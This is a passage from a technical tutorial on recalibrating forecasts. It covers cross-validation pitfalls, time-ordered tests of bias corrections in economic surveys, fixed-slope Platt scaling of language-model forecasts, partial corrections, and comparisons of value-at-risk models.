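4. Repeat with several other random divisions and average the results, so that the score doesn't hang on one division.
5. For future forecasts, fit a and b once more on all the cases.

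With five groups, each of B's lines is fitted to 16 cases, and his expected score is 13.5, which slightly understates how well the final line will do. In large samples the number of groups, k, hardly matters. Igoe and colleagues used two groups of 1,000 hypotheses in each domain. If the hypotheses are independent, estimating the coefficients added only about 0.0004 to Brier scores near 0.2.

Leave-one-out is k-fold cross-validation with k = n. For a least-squares line it needs no refitting, because each leave-one-out error equals the ordinary residual divided by 1 − h, where h = 1/n + (f − f̄)²/Σ(f − f̄)² (Rosset and Tibshirani). Forecasts far from the mean have a larger h, because they pull the line more strongly towards their own outcomes. *Parameter uncertainty in forecast recalibration* (2015) used leave-one-out on 20 years of winter forecasts by the UK Met Office, correcting each year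 with a map fitted to the other 19, on the grounds that outcomes a year apart are close to independent. Tippett and colleagues also prefer it when fitting a single line with no predictors to choose, since leaving out more years shortens the fitting sample further.

Leave-one-out is less reliable for deciding whether to recalibrate at all. In their simulations with 20 years of data, it selected the correction too often when the true slope was near 1 and too seldom when it was far from 1. When the slope was near 1, correcting only when leave-one-out selected it still worked better than correcting every time. It did slightly worse where the correction would have helped a great deal, because leave-one-out occasionally rejected the correction and missed a large improvement.

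Bootstrap intervals show how uncertain the recalibrated score is. The map has to be refitted in every draw:

1. Draw n cases from the data at random, with replacement.
2. Repeat the whole cross-fitting on this draw, keeping all copies of a case in the same group.
3. Record the recalibrated loss, MCB and DSC.
4. Do this a few thousand times and report the range that holds the middle 95% of each.

If copies of a case in a bootstrap draw end up in different groups, the case is used to fit its own correction and the recalibrated loss is again too low. If a and b stay fixed at their original values, the interval leaves out the uncertainty in the recalibration map, which is considerable with a few dozen cases. Even when both problems are avoided, a draw contains only about 63% of the distinct cases, so its maps are noisier than the original one and the recalibrated losses tend to be slightly too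 high.

### What a split should keep together

All of these methods assume that the cases left out are independent of the cases used for fitting. *Cross-Validation for Correlated Data* (2019) shows that cross-validation is generally biased when they are not, and derives a correction term. The usual remedy is simpler and keeps related cases together, so that each group is either left out or used for fitting as a whole.

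Murphy (2026; not the Murphy of the 1973 decomposition) tested a language-model forecaster in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*. The forecaster searches the web and revises a written summary of its beliefs before giving a probability. The test had 791 outcomes but only 355 distinct questions. Some questions asked, for instance, whether a share price would be above its forecast-day level after 7, 30 and 90 days, which makes three rows. Murphy used leave-one-record-out Platt scaling, correcting each row with a map fitted to the other 790. When the 30-day row is left out, the 7-day and 90-day rows stay in, and a share that is up after 30 days is often still up after 90. He therefore warns that the calibrated scores may be optimistic and do not establish performance on unseen questions.

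The optimism is probably small here. Even if the three outcomes of a question always coincided, so that D was 3, fitting two coefficients to 791 rows would make the error look about 1% too low. The optimism could be larger for a second version of the map, which adds a separate offset for each of nine question sources, some with few questions. It would also be far larger with 40 rows than with 791.

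The intervals also need care. For his comparisons with other systems, Murphy resampled single outcomes, which he notes doesn't account for the dependence between horizons of the same question. This method also holds the fitted maps fixed. For his tests of the system's components, he resampled whole questions instead.

What to keep together depends on what will be new when someone uses the map:

| The map is for | Keep together | Because the rows share |
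|---|---|---|
| New questions | All dates, horizons and repeated runs of a question | An outcome, or overlapping outcomes |
| New studies | All results from a study | Participants, materials and methods |
| New periods | All forecasts for a date, and for the dates around it | Shocks that move many outcomes at once |
| More rows like these, with independent errors | Nothing | No common noise |

Suppose a team forecasts the effects of 200 treatments from ten experiments. Splitting the data by treatment estimates how well the recalibration would work for further treatments in those ten experiments. If the team wants to forecast effects in an eleventh experiment, it should hold out one whole experiment at a time. The precision of that estimate will depend more on the number of experiments than on the number of treatments.

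The fitting set should also exclude forecasts made close to the dates being scored. A forecast made in March for the following 12 months shares most of its outcome period with one made in June, so leaving out only March does little to make the fitting data independent. Tippett's (2010) lecture slides, *Pitfalls of cross validation*, list leaving out too little data for independence as one of the two main mistakes. When rows share both questions and dates, the fitting set should exclude every row that shares a question or a date with the rows being scored.

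### The leave-one-out trap

Leave-one-out has a peculiar fault that appears when the forecasts contain little information. Take the extreme case, where the fitted slope is zero and the corrected forecast for each case is simply the mean of the other outcomes:

(n·ȳ − yᵢ)/(n − 1).

The average of the other outcomes falls linearly as the left-out outcome yᵢ rises, so its correlation with the outcomes is exactly −1. Suppose it rained on five days out of ten, and each day's forecast is the share of the other nine days with rain. The forecast is 4/9 for a rainy day and 5/9 for a dry day. Every dry day therefore gets a higher probability of rain than every rainy day, and the AUROC is 0.

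Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, scored the opposite dummy model, which outputs minus the mean of its training outcomes. Its AUROC was a perfect 1 on random data. They also tested ordinary models on data where nothing predicted the outcome, so a fair AUROC would average 0.5. Logistic regression with a penalty on large coefficients averaged 0.23. Random forests and nearest-neighbour models, whose predictions stay less close to the mean, averaged 0.48.

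Climate forecasters had encountered the problem decades earlier. *A Degeneracy in Cross-Validated Skill in Regression-Based Forecasts* (Barnston and Vandendool, 1993) reported strongly negative correlations when the predictors were weak and the fitting set included nearly all the data. Tippett and colleagues estimated that, with 20 cases, the loss in correlation is about 0.1 when the true correlation is 0.6 and more than 0.6 when there is no skill. In their ocean forecasts, the average correlation fell after every point-by-point correction, although adjusting forecasts with a line of positive slope cannot change their correlation with the observations.

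Larger groups weaken the effect but do not eliminate it. *Stacked Penalized Logistic Regression for Selecting Views in Multi-View Learning* (2018) proves that with k groups of equal size, the means of the fitting sets still correlate negatively with the outcomes unless every group has the same mean outcome.

When forecasting whether an event happens, one can choose the groups to leave out so that each contains the same share of events, if the number of cases allows it. Austin and colleagues got an average AUROC of 0.50 on random data when they left out one event and one non-event at a time. When they left out five cases at a time and only 10% of cases were events, an exact match was impossible and the AUROC stayed below 0.45. Their own remedy works for any share of events. For each case left out, they also remove a randomly chosen case with the opposite outcome from the fitting set, so that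 every fitting set has the same mix of outcomes. On 49 public datasets, this raised the median AUROC of logistic regression from 0.74 to 0.81.

With linear recalibration, it is easier to compute the correlation or AUROC from the stated forecasts, since a single line with a positive slope changes neither (if the correlation is computed on the scale of the fit). Squared error is safe to compute from the cross-fitted forecasts. In the extreme case, each error is n/(n − 1) times the ordinary deviation from the mean, which is the normal increase from having to estimate the mean. But one should never fit a second line to cross-fitted forecasts, because for the ten days of weather that line would have a slope of −9 and would turn forecasts of 4/9 and 5/9 into perfect forecasts of rain and no rain.

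### When the in-sample figure is the right one

The in-sample error is the right figure for claims about the data used in the fit, such as the lowest error any line could have achieved on them. If one forecaster's in-sample recalibrated error is still above a rival's stated error, no line could have closed the gap on those data. The optimism of the in-sample figure strengthens this conclusion, because it favours the forecaster who still did worse. The in-sample figure also fairly describes past errors. When Mincer and Zarnowitz attribute most of the error in set E's consumption forecasts to bias, they are dividing up the errors from eleven particular years.

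In-sample error after recalibration is the wrong measure of how well recalibrated forecasts will do, or of how much a user would gain by correcting the forecasts. It is also the wrong basis for choosing between maps of different flexibility. Isotonic regression can't have a higher in-sample squared error than a line with a positive slope, so an in-sample comparison can't favor the line. And if one forecaster is scored in-sample after recalibration while a rival is scored on forecasts as stated, the first has an advantage of about 2σ²/n.

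Whichever figure a study uses, it should also report the score of the forecasts as stated. That score involves no fitting, so it has no optimism. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data*, a guide for clinical research, repeats an earlier rule that researchers should measure how the unchanged model performs in new data before updating it there.

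### Picking the best of many forecasters

Choosing the forecaster with the best recalibrated score makes the in-sample estimate even more optimistic. If ten calibrated forecasters each have B's error variance and 20 cases, the apparent MCB of each is 1.2 on average. If their errors are also independent and normally distributed, the largest of the ten MCBs is 3.5 on average. Someone who picks the forecaster with the largest correction will think it cuts the error from 12 to about 8.5. But when a forecaster is already calibrated, the correction adds as much expected error on new outcomes as it removed in the sample, so the expected error is 15.5. Forecasters who answer the same questions share much of their noise, which weakens the effect but doesn't remove it.

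Cross-fitting each forecaster separately solves only part of this. It removes the optimism from fitting a and b, but the winner's score is still the lowest of ten noisy numbers, and some of its lead is luck. Tippett's other main mistake is to leave the selection outside the cross-validation. To include it, treat the choice of forecaster as one more thing to estimate:

1. Set one group of cases aside.
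2. On the remaining cases, cross-fit every forecaster and choose the one with the lowest loss.
3. Fit that forecaster's a and b on all the remaining cases.
4. Score the corrected forecasts on the group set aside.
5. Repeat for each group and average the losses.

The selected forecaster may differ from group to group. The average then estimates the loss from following the whole rule, "pick the best and recalibrate", rather than the loss of any one forecaster. If the selection keeps changing, there is too little data to tell which forecaster is best.

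## Applying a recalibration to later forecasts

Cross-fitting estimates how well a correction will do on new cases from the same process. But most users fit a correction to past forecasts and apply it to later ones, and the process may have changed in between. A correction can therefore fail either because there were too few past data to estimate a and b precisely or because the forecaster's bias has changed.

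### Imprecise estimates and changing biases

Let M again be the forecaster's past miscalibration, the average squared distance between her forecasts and the best line. Suppose that each forecast's distance from the best line is later c times what it used to be. If c = 1 her bias is unchanged, if c = 0 it has gone, and if c is negative it has reversed. With a line fitted to n independent past cases, the expected errors on later forecasts are

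- σ² + c²M for the forecasts as stated, and
- σ² + (1 − c)²M + 2σ²/n for the corrected forecasts.

The correction therefore pays off only if

(2c − 1)·M > 2σ²/n.

When c = 1, this is the break-even rule. With unlimited data, the right-hand side is zero, and the correction still helps only if more than half of the old bias persists. Suppose a forecaster's forecasts used to be 3 too high on average and are now 1 too high. Subtracting 3 makes them 2 too low, which raises her squared bias from 1 to 4.

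A longer record makes the estimates more precise, but it doesn't correct for a change that has already happened. It can even make the recalibration less accurate, because the older cases may reflect a bias that the forecaster no longer has.

### A test in time order

To find out whether a correction would have helped in practice, one can replay the record as a user would have experienced it:

1. Set aside the earliest forecasts as a starting window.
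2. At the next date, estimate a and b from the forecasts whose outcomes were known by then.
3. Use them to correct the forecast made at that date.
4. Record the squared errors of the corrected and the uncorrected forecast.
5. Move forward one date and repeat, adding to the two totals.

The second step is easy to get wrong. Someone correcting a three-quarter-ahead forecast in the second quarter of 2020 knows outcomes only up to the first quarter, so the latest forecast she can learn from was made a year earlier. For statistics that agencies revise, she also needs the figures as published at the time.

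The result is the share of squared error that the correction removed:

gain = (total for stated forecasts − total for corrected forecasts) / total for stated forecasts.

A gain of 0.10 means that the correction lowered the mean squared error by 10%, and a negative gain means that it raised it.

It helps to plot the running total of a correction's gains over time as well as report the final figure. In *A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation of Biases in Expectation Formation*, Eva and Winkler (2023) tested a correction that adjusts each forecast in proportion to the forecasters' latest revision. It improved forecasts of consumer price inflation by 1.5% overall, but most of the gain came in 2021 and 2022, and the correction made the forecasts worse between 2007 and 2020. It improved forecasts of the federal funds rate, the US central bank's policy rate, by 20%, and the running total rose through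 almost the whole period. A user would have much more reason to rely on the correction for the federal funds rate than on the one for inflation.

### What happened to the Mincer–Zarnowitz correction

Eva and Winkler ran the time-ordered test on many of the biases that economists have reported in surveys. Their professional forecasts came from two US sources. They took 12 macroeconomic variables from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which began in 1968, and eight interest rates and three differences between rates from Blue Chip Financial Forecasts. They mainly studied each panel's average forecast for three quarters ahead and scored it against the first published outcomes. They started with an estimation sample of 40 quarters and added each new outcome as it became available.

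One of the corrections was the Mincer–Zarnowitz line. Another estimated only the average error. These are some of the gains:

| Forecast of | Average error only: in-sample | Out-of-sample | Intercept and slope: in-sample | Out-of-sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP-deflator inflation | −0.025 | −0.416 | −0.061 | −0.476 |
| Consumer price inflation | −0.008 | −0.073 | 0.013 | −0.043 |
| Real GDP growth | 0.006 | −0.040 | −0.004 | −0.153 |
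| Federal funds rate | 0.121 | 0.061 | 0.134 | −0.007 |
| 10-year Treasury yield | 0.323 | 0.295 | 0.337 | 0.054 |
| Aaa corporate bond yield | 0.268 | 0.225 | 0.260 | −0.125 |
| Baa corporate bond yield | 0.439 | 0.402 | 0.442 | 0.238 |

Correcting both intercept and slope in real time would have raised the squared error for 13 of the 23 series, including a 48% increase for inflation in the GDP deflator, a broad price index. The error would have fallen for only three of the 12 macroeconomic series, by at most 2.7%, but for six of the eight interest rates.

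Some of the in-sample gains are negative because Eva and Winkler fitted the in-sample line to all the quarters but added up the squared errors only after the first 40, so that both figures would cover the same period. A fitted line cannot do worse than the stated forecasts over the whole sample it was fitted to, but it can do worse over part of that sample.

For example, suppose forecasts are 3 too low on average for 40 quarters and then right on average for 80, and their other errors have a variance of 4 throughout. Over all 120 quarters the forecasts are 1 too low on average, so adding 1 to each lowers the mean squared error from 7 to 6. But over the last 80 quarters it raises the mean squared error from 4 to 5, a proportional gain of −0.25.

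A real-time correction does even worse in this example. It starts by adding 3, and this amount falls only slowly as new quarters join the old ones in the estimate. If the errors are independent and each outcome is known immediately, the correction raises the mean squared error over the last 80 quarters from 4 to about 7.1. Imprecise estimation accounts for less than 0.1 of the extra 3.1, and the changed bias accounts for the rest.

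### Why the bias in interest-rate forecasts lasted

The average error was a reliable guide for interest rates because it kept the same sign for decades. Rates fell over most of the period, and forecasters kept lowering their forecasts by too little, so subtracting their average past error would usually have moved the next forecast in the right direction. Eva and Winkler think this also explains why several other corrections worked for interest rates, including the Mincer–Zarnowitz line, whose intercept picks up the average error.

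Such a correction depends on the trend continuing. In the University of Michigan's household survey, average expectations of inflation over the next 12 months stayed above actual inflation for about two decades from 1990, and correcting for the average error steadily reduced the squared error. After 2020, inflation rose much faster than expectations. The correction still reduced the Michigan survey's squared error by 2.8% overall, but it raised the squared error by 10% in the Survey of Consumer Expectations, another household survey, which began only in 2013. Correcting the slope as well raised that survey's squared error by 149%, although it seemed to lower the error by 36% in-sample.

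For individual households, the Mincer–Zarnowitz correction removed 62% of the squared error in the Michigan survey and 63% in the newer one. The estimated b was close to zero, so the correction replaced every household's answer with nearly the same number. Individual answers varied far more than inflation did, and the differences between them contained little information about inflation.

Professional forecasters also differ from each other too much. Eva and Winkler predicted each forecaster's error from the gap between her previous forecast and the panel's average. Only this correction improved the forecasts for all 23 series, with gains of 1% to 21%. They call this excessive disagreement the most stable departure from rational expectations in the professional surveys.

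### Is the test too weak?

If the bias is constant, a regression on the full sample will detect it more often than a time-ordered test, which starts with only 40 quarters of data and is penalized for its early mistakes. Eva and Winkler accept this, but argue that researchers can rarely be confident that the bias is constant. They add that knowing about a past bias has limited use if it doesn't help improve the next forecast.

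They also argue that if small samples were the problem, the corrections should work better on individual forecasts, which are far more numerous. The Mincer–Zarnowitz correction helped individual forecasts for 12 of the 23 series and average forecasts for ten. This argument is weaker than it looks because all the forecasters in a quarter face the same outcome and are mostly surprised by the same events, so a hundred forecasts for one quarter add much less information than forecasts for a hundred different quarters.

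The size of the losses is better evidence. With 40 independent cases, estimating two coefficients adds about 5% to the squared error. Because three-quarter-ahead errors overlap, this increase can start at roughly 20%, but it falls as the sample grows. Imprecise coefficient estimates could therefore easily explain the 0.7% loss for the federal funds rate. They are a less convincing explanation for the 48% loss for GDP-deflator inflation, unless the errors in the starting window were much noisier than later ones.

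To allow for biases that change over time, Eva and Winkler estimated them from a rolling window of the latest 40 quarters. This generally didn't help, because the shorter window made the estimates noisier, and the added noise outweighed the benefit of using more recent data.

### A fixed slope for language-model forecasts

Choosing the coefficients in advance avoids estimation error. Two tests on language models used Platt scaling with the intercept set to 0 and the slope to √3, about 1.73, which turns a 70% forecast into 81% and a 30% forecast into 19%. The adjustment improved the forecasts in one test and made them worse in the other.

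The number comes from a theory about averaging experts' forecasts. Because each expert knows only part of the evidence, the average tends to be too cautious, and moving it away from the prior (the probability before anyone's evidence) can improve it. Neyman and Roughgarden, in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021), show that the right amount depends on how much evidence the experts share. The average needs no adjustment if they all have the same evidence and a large one if their evidence is independent, so any fixed factor is a compromise. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), a thesis that includes this work, describes the method as moving the average away from the prior by a constant factor. Using the factor as a slope on the log-odds scale, with no intercept, moves forecasts away from 50% instead. The two directions match for every forecast only if the prior is 50%.

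Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, applied the slope to the average of ten runs of a system based on OpenAI's o3 model, which searched the news before forecasting. On 498 questions from the benchmark ForecastBench, the Brier score fell from 0.1140 to 0.1076. They also tried corrections with fitted coefficients, estimated either from the other 497 questions or from a different benchmark:

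| Correction | Slope fixed at √3 | Fitted on the other questions | Fitted on another benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | 0.1076 | 0.1071 | 0.1104 |
| Isotonic regression | – | 0.1097 | 0.1134 |
| Least squares | – | 0.1119 | 0.1125 |

The fixed slope was chosen to avoid overfitting to the benchmark. It did almost as well as a slope fitted on the same benchmark, while coefficients from the other benchmark produced only about half the gain.

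*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, which comes partly from the same laboratory, reports the second test. The slope of √3 raised the Brier score from 0.1517 to 0.1542 on forecasts from GPT-5.1 with web search. The 1,587 questions were from May to July 2026, and the score gave equal weight to questions from prediction markets and questions generated from datasets.

One difference is that the second test seems to have corrected single runs. The paper describes the input as an ensemble mean, but 0.1517 is the score of a single run, and the average of ten runs scored 0.1417. Averaging ten independent runs removes nine-tenths of the variance between them, so the gap between these scores implies a variance of about 0.0111, or a standard deviation of 11 percentage points. In the o3 test, a single run scored 0.1182, which implies a variance of 0.0047, and averaging removed most of it before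 the correction. The forecasts corrected in the second test therefore contained more than twenty times as much of this variance, and a slope of √3 triples it for forecasts near 50%.

Noise is probably not the only reason that GPT-5.1's forecasts, or forecasts on the newer questions, needed less stretching. In hindsight, the best slope for the o3 system was 2.27. If its forecasts had a standard deviation of about 30 percentage points, adding as much noise as GPT-5.1's forecasts had would have lowered that slope by only about a tenth, to about 2. A slope of √3 does worse than no correction only when the best slope is below about 1.37, because the score is roughly quadratic in the slope.

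The most likely reason is that the two models hedged to different degrees. Alur and colleagues report that language models pull their forecasts towards 50%, for example stating 60% when the true chance is 85%, and suggest that training on human feedback causes this. Such hedging would also explain why the average of ten runs of one model needed a slope larger than √3, even though the runs presumably share much of their evidence. The prompt in the second test included a warning that GPT-5.1's score would penalize overconfidence. That warning can't explain the loss, because it should have made the model hedge more and the correction more useful.

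The paper does not report the result of applying the √3 slope to GPT-5.1's ten-run average, which would show how much the averaging mattered. Without that result, there is no special reason to use √3 for a new system. A slope estimated from that system's forecasts on a few hundred resolved questions would be more reliable.

### Correcting the intercept, the slope or both

Estimating fewer coefficients is another way to reduce the risk. There are four basic choices:

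| Correction | New forecast | Suitable when |
|---|---|---|
| None | f | The record is short or the bias keeps changing |
| Intercept only | f + a | Forecasts are steadily too high or too low |
| Slope only | m + b·(f − m) | Forecasts are right on average but vary too much or too little |
| Both | a + b·f | Both errors are large and stable |

Applying a slope without an intercept requires a fixed point m, the forecast that the correction leaves unchanged. This might be a long-run average, or 50% for probabilities corrected on the log-odds scale. The choice of m needs a reason, because a badly chosen m adds bias.

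For all eight interest rates in Eva and Winkler's results, correcting only the average error did better out-of-sample than correcting the slope as well. For the 10-year yield, correcting only the average error produced a gain of 30%, compared with 5% when the slope was also corrected. For Aaa bonds, the results were a gain of 23% and a loss of 13%, respectively. In-sample, correcting both looked better for seven of the eight rates. Eva and Winkler note that in small samples it is hard to separate the effect of a constant from that of a variable that changes slowly, as interest-rate forecasts do.

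Leaving out the intercept can also help. Eva and Winkler used each forecaster's latest revision to predict errors in individual forecasts of GDP-deflator inflation. The correction improved accuracy slightly without an intercept but performed very badly with one, because the intercept corrects for the average error, which was unstable in these forecasts.

### Correcting part of the way

A user doesn't have to apply the whole correction. She can give it a weight w between 0 and 1:

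new forecast = (1 − w)·f + w·(a + b·f).

This shrinks the intercept towards 0 and the slope towards 1, their values for a calibrated forecaster. For forecaster A, with her M of 32.04, her σ² of 5.76 and a line fitted to 20 cases, the expected errors on later forecasts are:

| Share of the bias that persists (c) | As stated | Half correction | Full correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 13.9 | 6.3 |
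| 0.5 | 13.8 | 5.9 | 14.3 |
| 0 | 5.8 | 13.9 | 38.4 |

The half correction gives up some of the gain if the bias lasts, in return for a much smaller loss if it disappears. The weight that minimises the expected error is

w = c·M / (M + 2σ²/n),

so both a changing bias and a short record call for a smaller correction.

If the bias is stable, the Mincer–Zarnowitz test gives an estimate of this weight. The in-sample MCB averages M + 2σ²/n, and dividing it by an estimate of 2σ²/n gives the test's F statistic. The estimated weight is therefore 1 − 1/F, or zero if F is below 1. The ten forecasts of plant and equipment spending in Mincer and Zarnowitz's set E had an F of 3.7, which gives a weight of 0.73 and moves the slope from 0.605 to 0.71. This estimate is only rough because F is noisy in small samples. It also doesn't help estimate c, which can be judged only from a time-ordered record or knowledge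 of the forecaster.

When there are several groups of forecasts, such as different domains or sources, one can shrink each group's coefficients towards those fitted to all the groups together. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, did this for weights that combine language-model forecasts with existing ones from prediction markets, crowds and statistical models. A source with n resolved questions got

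n/(n + 50) · (its own weights) + 50/(n + 50) · (the pooled weights).

With 50 resolved questions, the two sets of weights count equally, and with 200, the source's own weights count for 80%. The same formula works for a and b.

At each date, the procedure used only outcomes already available, and it returned the existing forecast unchanged until 150 questions had resolved. On 4,974 questions, the version with source-specific weights had a Brier score of 0.0732, compared with 0.0743 for a single set of weights and 0.0757 for the existing forecasts after recalibration. On a separate set of 1,173 later questions, the improvement over the existing forecasts was similar, at 0.0023. This is encouraging but doesn't confirm the gain, because the 95% interval, from −0.0004 to 0.0049, includes zero.

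### Letting tests choose the correction

Vergouwe and colleagues devised a closed-testing procedure for deciding how far to update a clinical risk model. *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression* extends it to outcomes with more than two categories. The procedure compares simpler options with a complete refit, using likelihood-ratio tests:

1. Compare the original model with the refitted one. If the refit isn't significantly better, keep the original and stop.
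2. Otherwise, compare a new intercept with the refit. If the refit isn't significantly better, use the new intercept and stop.
3. Otherwise, compare a new intercept and slope with the refit. Use the new intercept and slope unless the refit is significantly better.

If the original model is correct, a first test with a 5% threshold limits changes to about 5% of samples, however many options follow.

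Someone who has only the forecasts can apply the same idea in two steps, with a map that has both an intercept and a slope as the fullest correction. For probabilities, a correction is justified only if fitting both coefficients lowers twice the total log loss by more than 5.99. If it does, the slope is worth adding only if it lowers twice the total log loss by more than 3.84 compared with a new intercept alone. These thresholds assume independent cases.

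Closed testing leads to fewer updates than updating on a schedule. In *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, updating every quarter produced 24 updates, and closed testing produced fewer than scheduled updating at every interval tested. Fewer updates are an advantage if each one needs approval or new software. But because the 5% threshold is stricter than the break-even rule, someone who cares only about accuracy would do better with a partial correction.

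Neither approach is enough if the miscalibration doesn't follow a simple pattern. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* warns that changing the intercept or slope is difficult when predictors have different effects in the new patients and the calibration plot is inconsistent across the range of risks. Researchers may then have to re-estimate the effects of individual predictors.

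### When people act on the forecast

So far we have assumed that forecasts do not affect outcomes. This is reasonable for rain, but a central bank that sees a forecast of high inflation may raise interest rates and so bring inflation down. In such cases, a slope other than 1 is not necessarily a mistake. *Forecasting with Feedback* (Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu, 2024) shows this with a model of a forecaster and a policymaker.

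In the simplest version, inflation would be θ without any action, and the forecaster knows θ. The policymaker has a target T and responds to the forecast f by changing inflation by x·(T − f). The forecaster doesn't know how strong the response x will be, only its mean μ and variance τ². Inflation is then

y = θ + x·(T − f) + noise.

The further the forecast is from the target, the larger and less predictable the response. A forecaster who wants the lowest expected squared error therefore states a number slightly closer to the target than the inflation she expects, accepting a small bias to make the outcome more predictable.

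Suppose the target is 2%, inflation would be 4% without action, and x has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1. A forecast of 3% would be right on average, because the expected response lowers inflation by one point. Its expected squared error, leaving out the noise, is 1.0. A forecast of 2.8% leads to average inflation of 3.2%, so it is 0.4 points too low on average, but its expected squared error is 0.4² + 0.8² = 0.8, the lowest the forecaster can achieve.

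An analyst who regressed inflation on such forecasts would find a slope of 1 + τ²/(1 + μ) = 1.5 and an intercept of −1, and would correct a forecast of 2.8% to 3.2%. The correction works if the policymaker never sees it, because average inflation is 3.2% when she acts on the 2.8% forecast. But if she acts on the corrected forecast, average inflation falls to 2.8% and the expected squared error doubles to 1.6. The fitted line describes the relationship between inflation and the original forecasts, and publishing corrected forecasts changes that relationship.

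The slope also depends on how the policymaker reads the forecast. When she takes it at face value, with μ = 0.98 and τ² = 0.1, the slope is 1.05. If she instead works out θ from the forecast and responds to θ, and the forecaster allows for this, the slope is −0.22. Her response then offsets 98% of any change in θ on average, so for each point that θ rises, expected inflation rises by only 0.02 and the forecast falls by about 0.09. The slope is therefore negative even though the policymaker can recover θ exactly from the forecast.

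Feedback alone doesn't produce these effects. If the forecaster knows exactly how the policymaker will respond, she can allow for it fully, so the slope returns to 1 and the bias to 0. The same happens if the response is uncertain but doesn't depend on the forecast.

Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu offer the model as one possible explanation for the record of the Federal Reserve staff's Greenbook inflation forecasts. They estimated the Mincer–Zarnowitz slope for forecasts four quarters ahead, using rolling windows of 40 quarters. The slope was near 1 from the mid-1980s to the early 1990s and again by the end of the 1990s, became clearly negative in the mid-2000s, and was later indistinguishable from zero. The sign of the average error also changed. They don't claim that feedback is the only cause. Economists often treat Greenbook forecasts as conditional on an assumed path of interest rates, in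 which case the forecasts may not account for the policy response at all.

The model also predicts that forecasts will be too low when inflation would otherwise be above target and too high when it would otherwise be below. This resembles the pattern that Seong and Lee found in the Bank of Korea's forecasts, but a forecaster with too much faith in the target would also produce it. The regression can't distinguish the two explanations. An outside investor can use the fitted line to correct the forecasts in either case, as long as the policymaker's behaviour stays the same, but the bank itself should correct its forecasts only if the model's explanation is wrong.

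## Comparing forecasters before and after recalibration

Two forecasters can swap ranks after recalibration, as A and B did. The choice of comparison therefore depends on what the user will do with the forecasts.

| Aim | Compare |
|---|---|
| Use the forecasts as stated | Average losses as stated |
| Use them with a correction learned from past results | Recalibrated losses on cases that played no part in the fit |
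| Find out why one forecaster does better | MCB and DSC |

A comparison should use only corrections that the user can make. Suppose a shipping company has ten years of forecasts from one forecaster but only the twenty most recent forecasts from another. It can correct the first forecaster's recent forecasts with a line fitted to the earlier years, but twenty forecasts may be too few to fit a line for the second. On the twenty cases they share, the company should compare the first forecaster's corrected forecasts with the second's uncorrected ones, because those are the forecasts it would use.

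MCB and DSC help show whether a forecaster needs better calibration or better information. When two forecasters predict the same cases, UNC is the same for both, so the difference in their losses is the difference in MCB minus the difference in DSC. A forecaster with better information but worse calibration may therefore have the higher or the lower loss. If the two predict different cases, UNC can also differ, and a higher DSC may only mean that the outcomes varied more.

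### Forecasts of market risk

Banks forecast value-at-risk. At the 1% level, this is the daily return that the market should fall below on only one day in a hundred. A day when it does so is called a breach. The usual loss for these forecasts is the check loss, which is 0.99 times the gap between forecast and return on a breach and 0.01 times the gap on any other day. On average, this loss is lowest for the true 1% quantile.

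Dimitriadis and Puke added these forecasts to their comparison of HAR, which uses price movements within the day, and GARCH, which uses only daily returns. They got the 1% quantile from each model's variance forecast by assuming a normal distribution. They also included historical simulation, which takes the 1% quantile of daily returns over the last 250 trading days.

| Forecast | Method | Calibration test, p | Loss | MCB | DSC | UNC |
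|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | HAR | 0.001 | 1.775 | 0.034 | 6.732 | 8.473 |
| Variance | GARCH | 0.991 | 2.522 | 0.000 | 5.951 | 8.473 |
| 1% quantile | HAR | 0.003 | 4.018 | 0.270 | 1.831 | 5.579 |
| 1% quantile | GARCH | 0.006 | 4.089 | 0.148 | 1.638 | 5.579 |
| 1% quantile | Historical simulation | 0.321 | 5.114 | 0.077 | 0.543 | 5.579 |

For the variance, HAR has a lower loss but is the only method that fails the calibration test. For the 1% quantile, only historical simulation passes, although it has by far the highest loss and less than a third of HAR's DSC. Historical simulation improves on a constant forecast by 8%, and HAR by 28%. Recalibrating all three methods would widen HAR's lead over historical simulation from 1.10 to 1.29.

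Historical simulation changes slowly because each new day replaces only one of the 250 days it uses. A nearly constant forecast has few ways to be miscalibrated beyond being too high or too low throughout, while a forecast that changes a lot from day to day also has to change by the right amount. Dimitriadis and Puke found that models with more information generally had higher DSC and often higher MCB too.

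### What follows for banking rules

The Basel framework, the international standard for bank capital, relies on calibration tests such as the "traffic light" test, which counts the days when returns fall below the forecast. In these data, returns fell below the 1% forecast on 1.3% of days for historical simulation, 1.8% for GARCH and 2.3% for HAR. Dimitriadis and Puke conclude that such rules may give banks the wrong incentive, because a regulator could reject the best forecasts as invalid and accept a method that reacts slowly when a crisis begins.

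A regulator has reason to object to HAR's uncorrected forecasts. A bank that holds just enough capital to cover the loss that HAR gives a 1% chance of being exceeded will run short more than twice as often as it should. But HAR has the lowest check loss despite this fault, and a correction learned from past breaches might remove much of the fault. Such a correction would not make historical simulation react faster. A rule based on both the check loss and the number of breaches would account for HAR's excess breaches and historical simulation's slow reaction.

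Stricter calibration tests can also detect some of what historical simulation misses. Dimitriadis and Puke ran seven tests on the 1% forecasts. At the 5% significance level, historical simulation failed three, while HAR, GARCH and two other models failed all seven. Two of those three tests check whether breaches on the previous four days help to predict a breach today, and historical simulation failed both clearly (p = 0.002 and 0.004). The third was the Basel count, where its p-value was 0.024 and the other models' were below 0.001.

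Returns fell below the 5% quantile forecast from historical simulation on 5.2% of days, so a test that only counts these breaches does not reject the model. The calibration test that regresses returns on the forecasts did reject it (p = 0.013), while the other four models passed.

### Testing for equal MCB and equal DSC

Differences in MCB or DSC can arise by chance, so Dimitriadis and Puke developed a test for each. The test for equal MCB starts like this:

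1. Fit a recalibration line for each forecaster, using the loss that the comparison reports.
2. For each case, subtract the recalibrated loss from the stated loss. The average of these differences is the forecaster's MCB.
3. For each case, subtract the second forecaster's difference from the first's. The average is now the gap between the two MCBs.
4. Divide this average by its standard error, allowing for correlation between nearby dates, and compare the result with a normal distribution.

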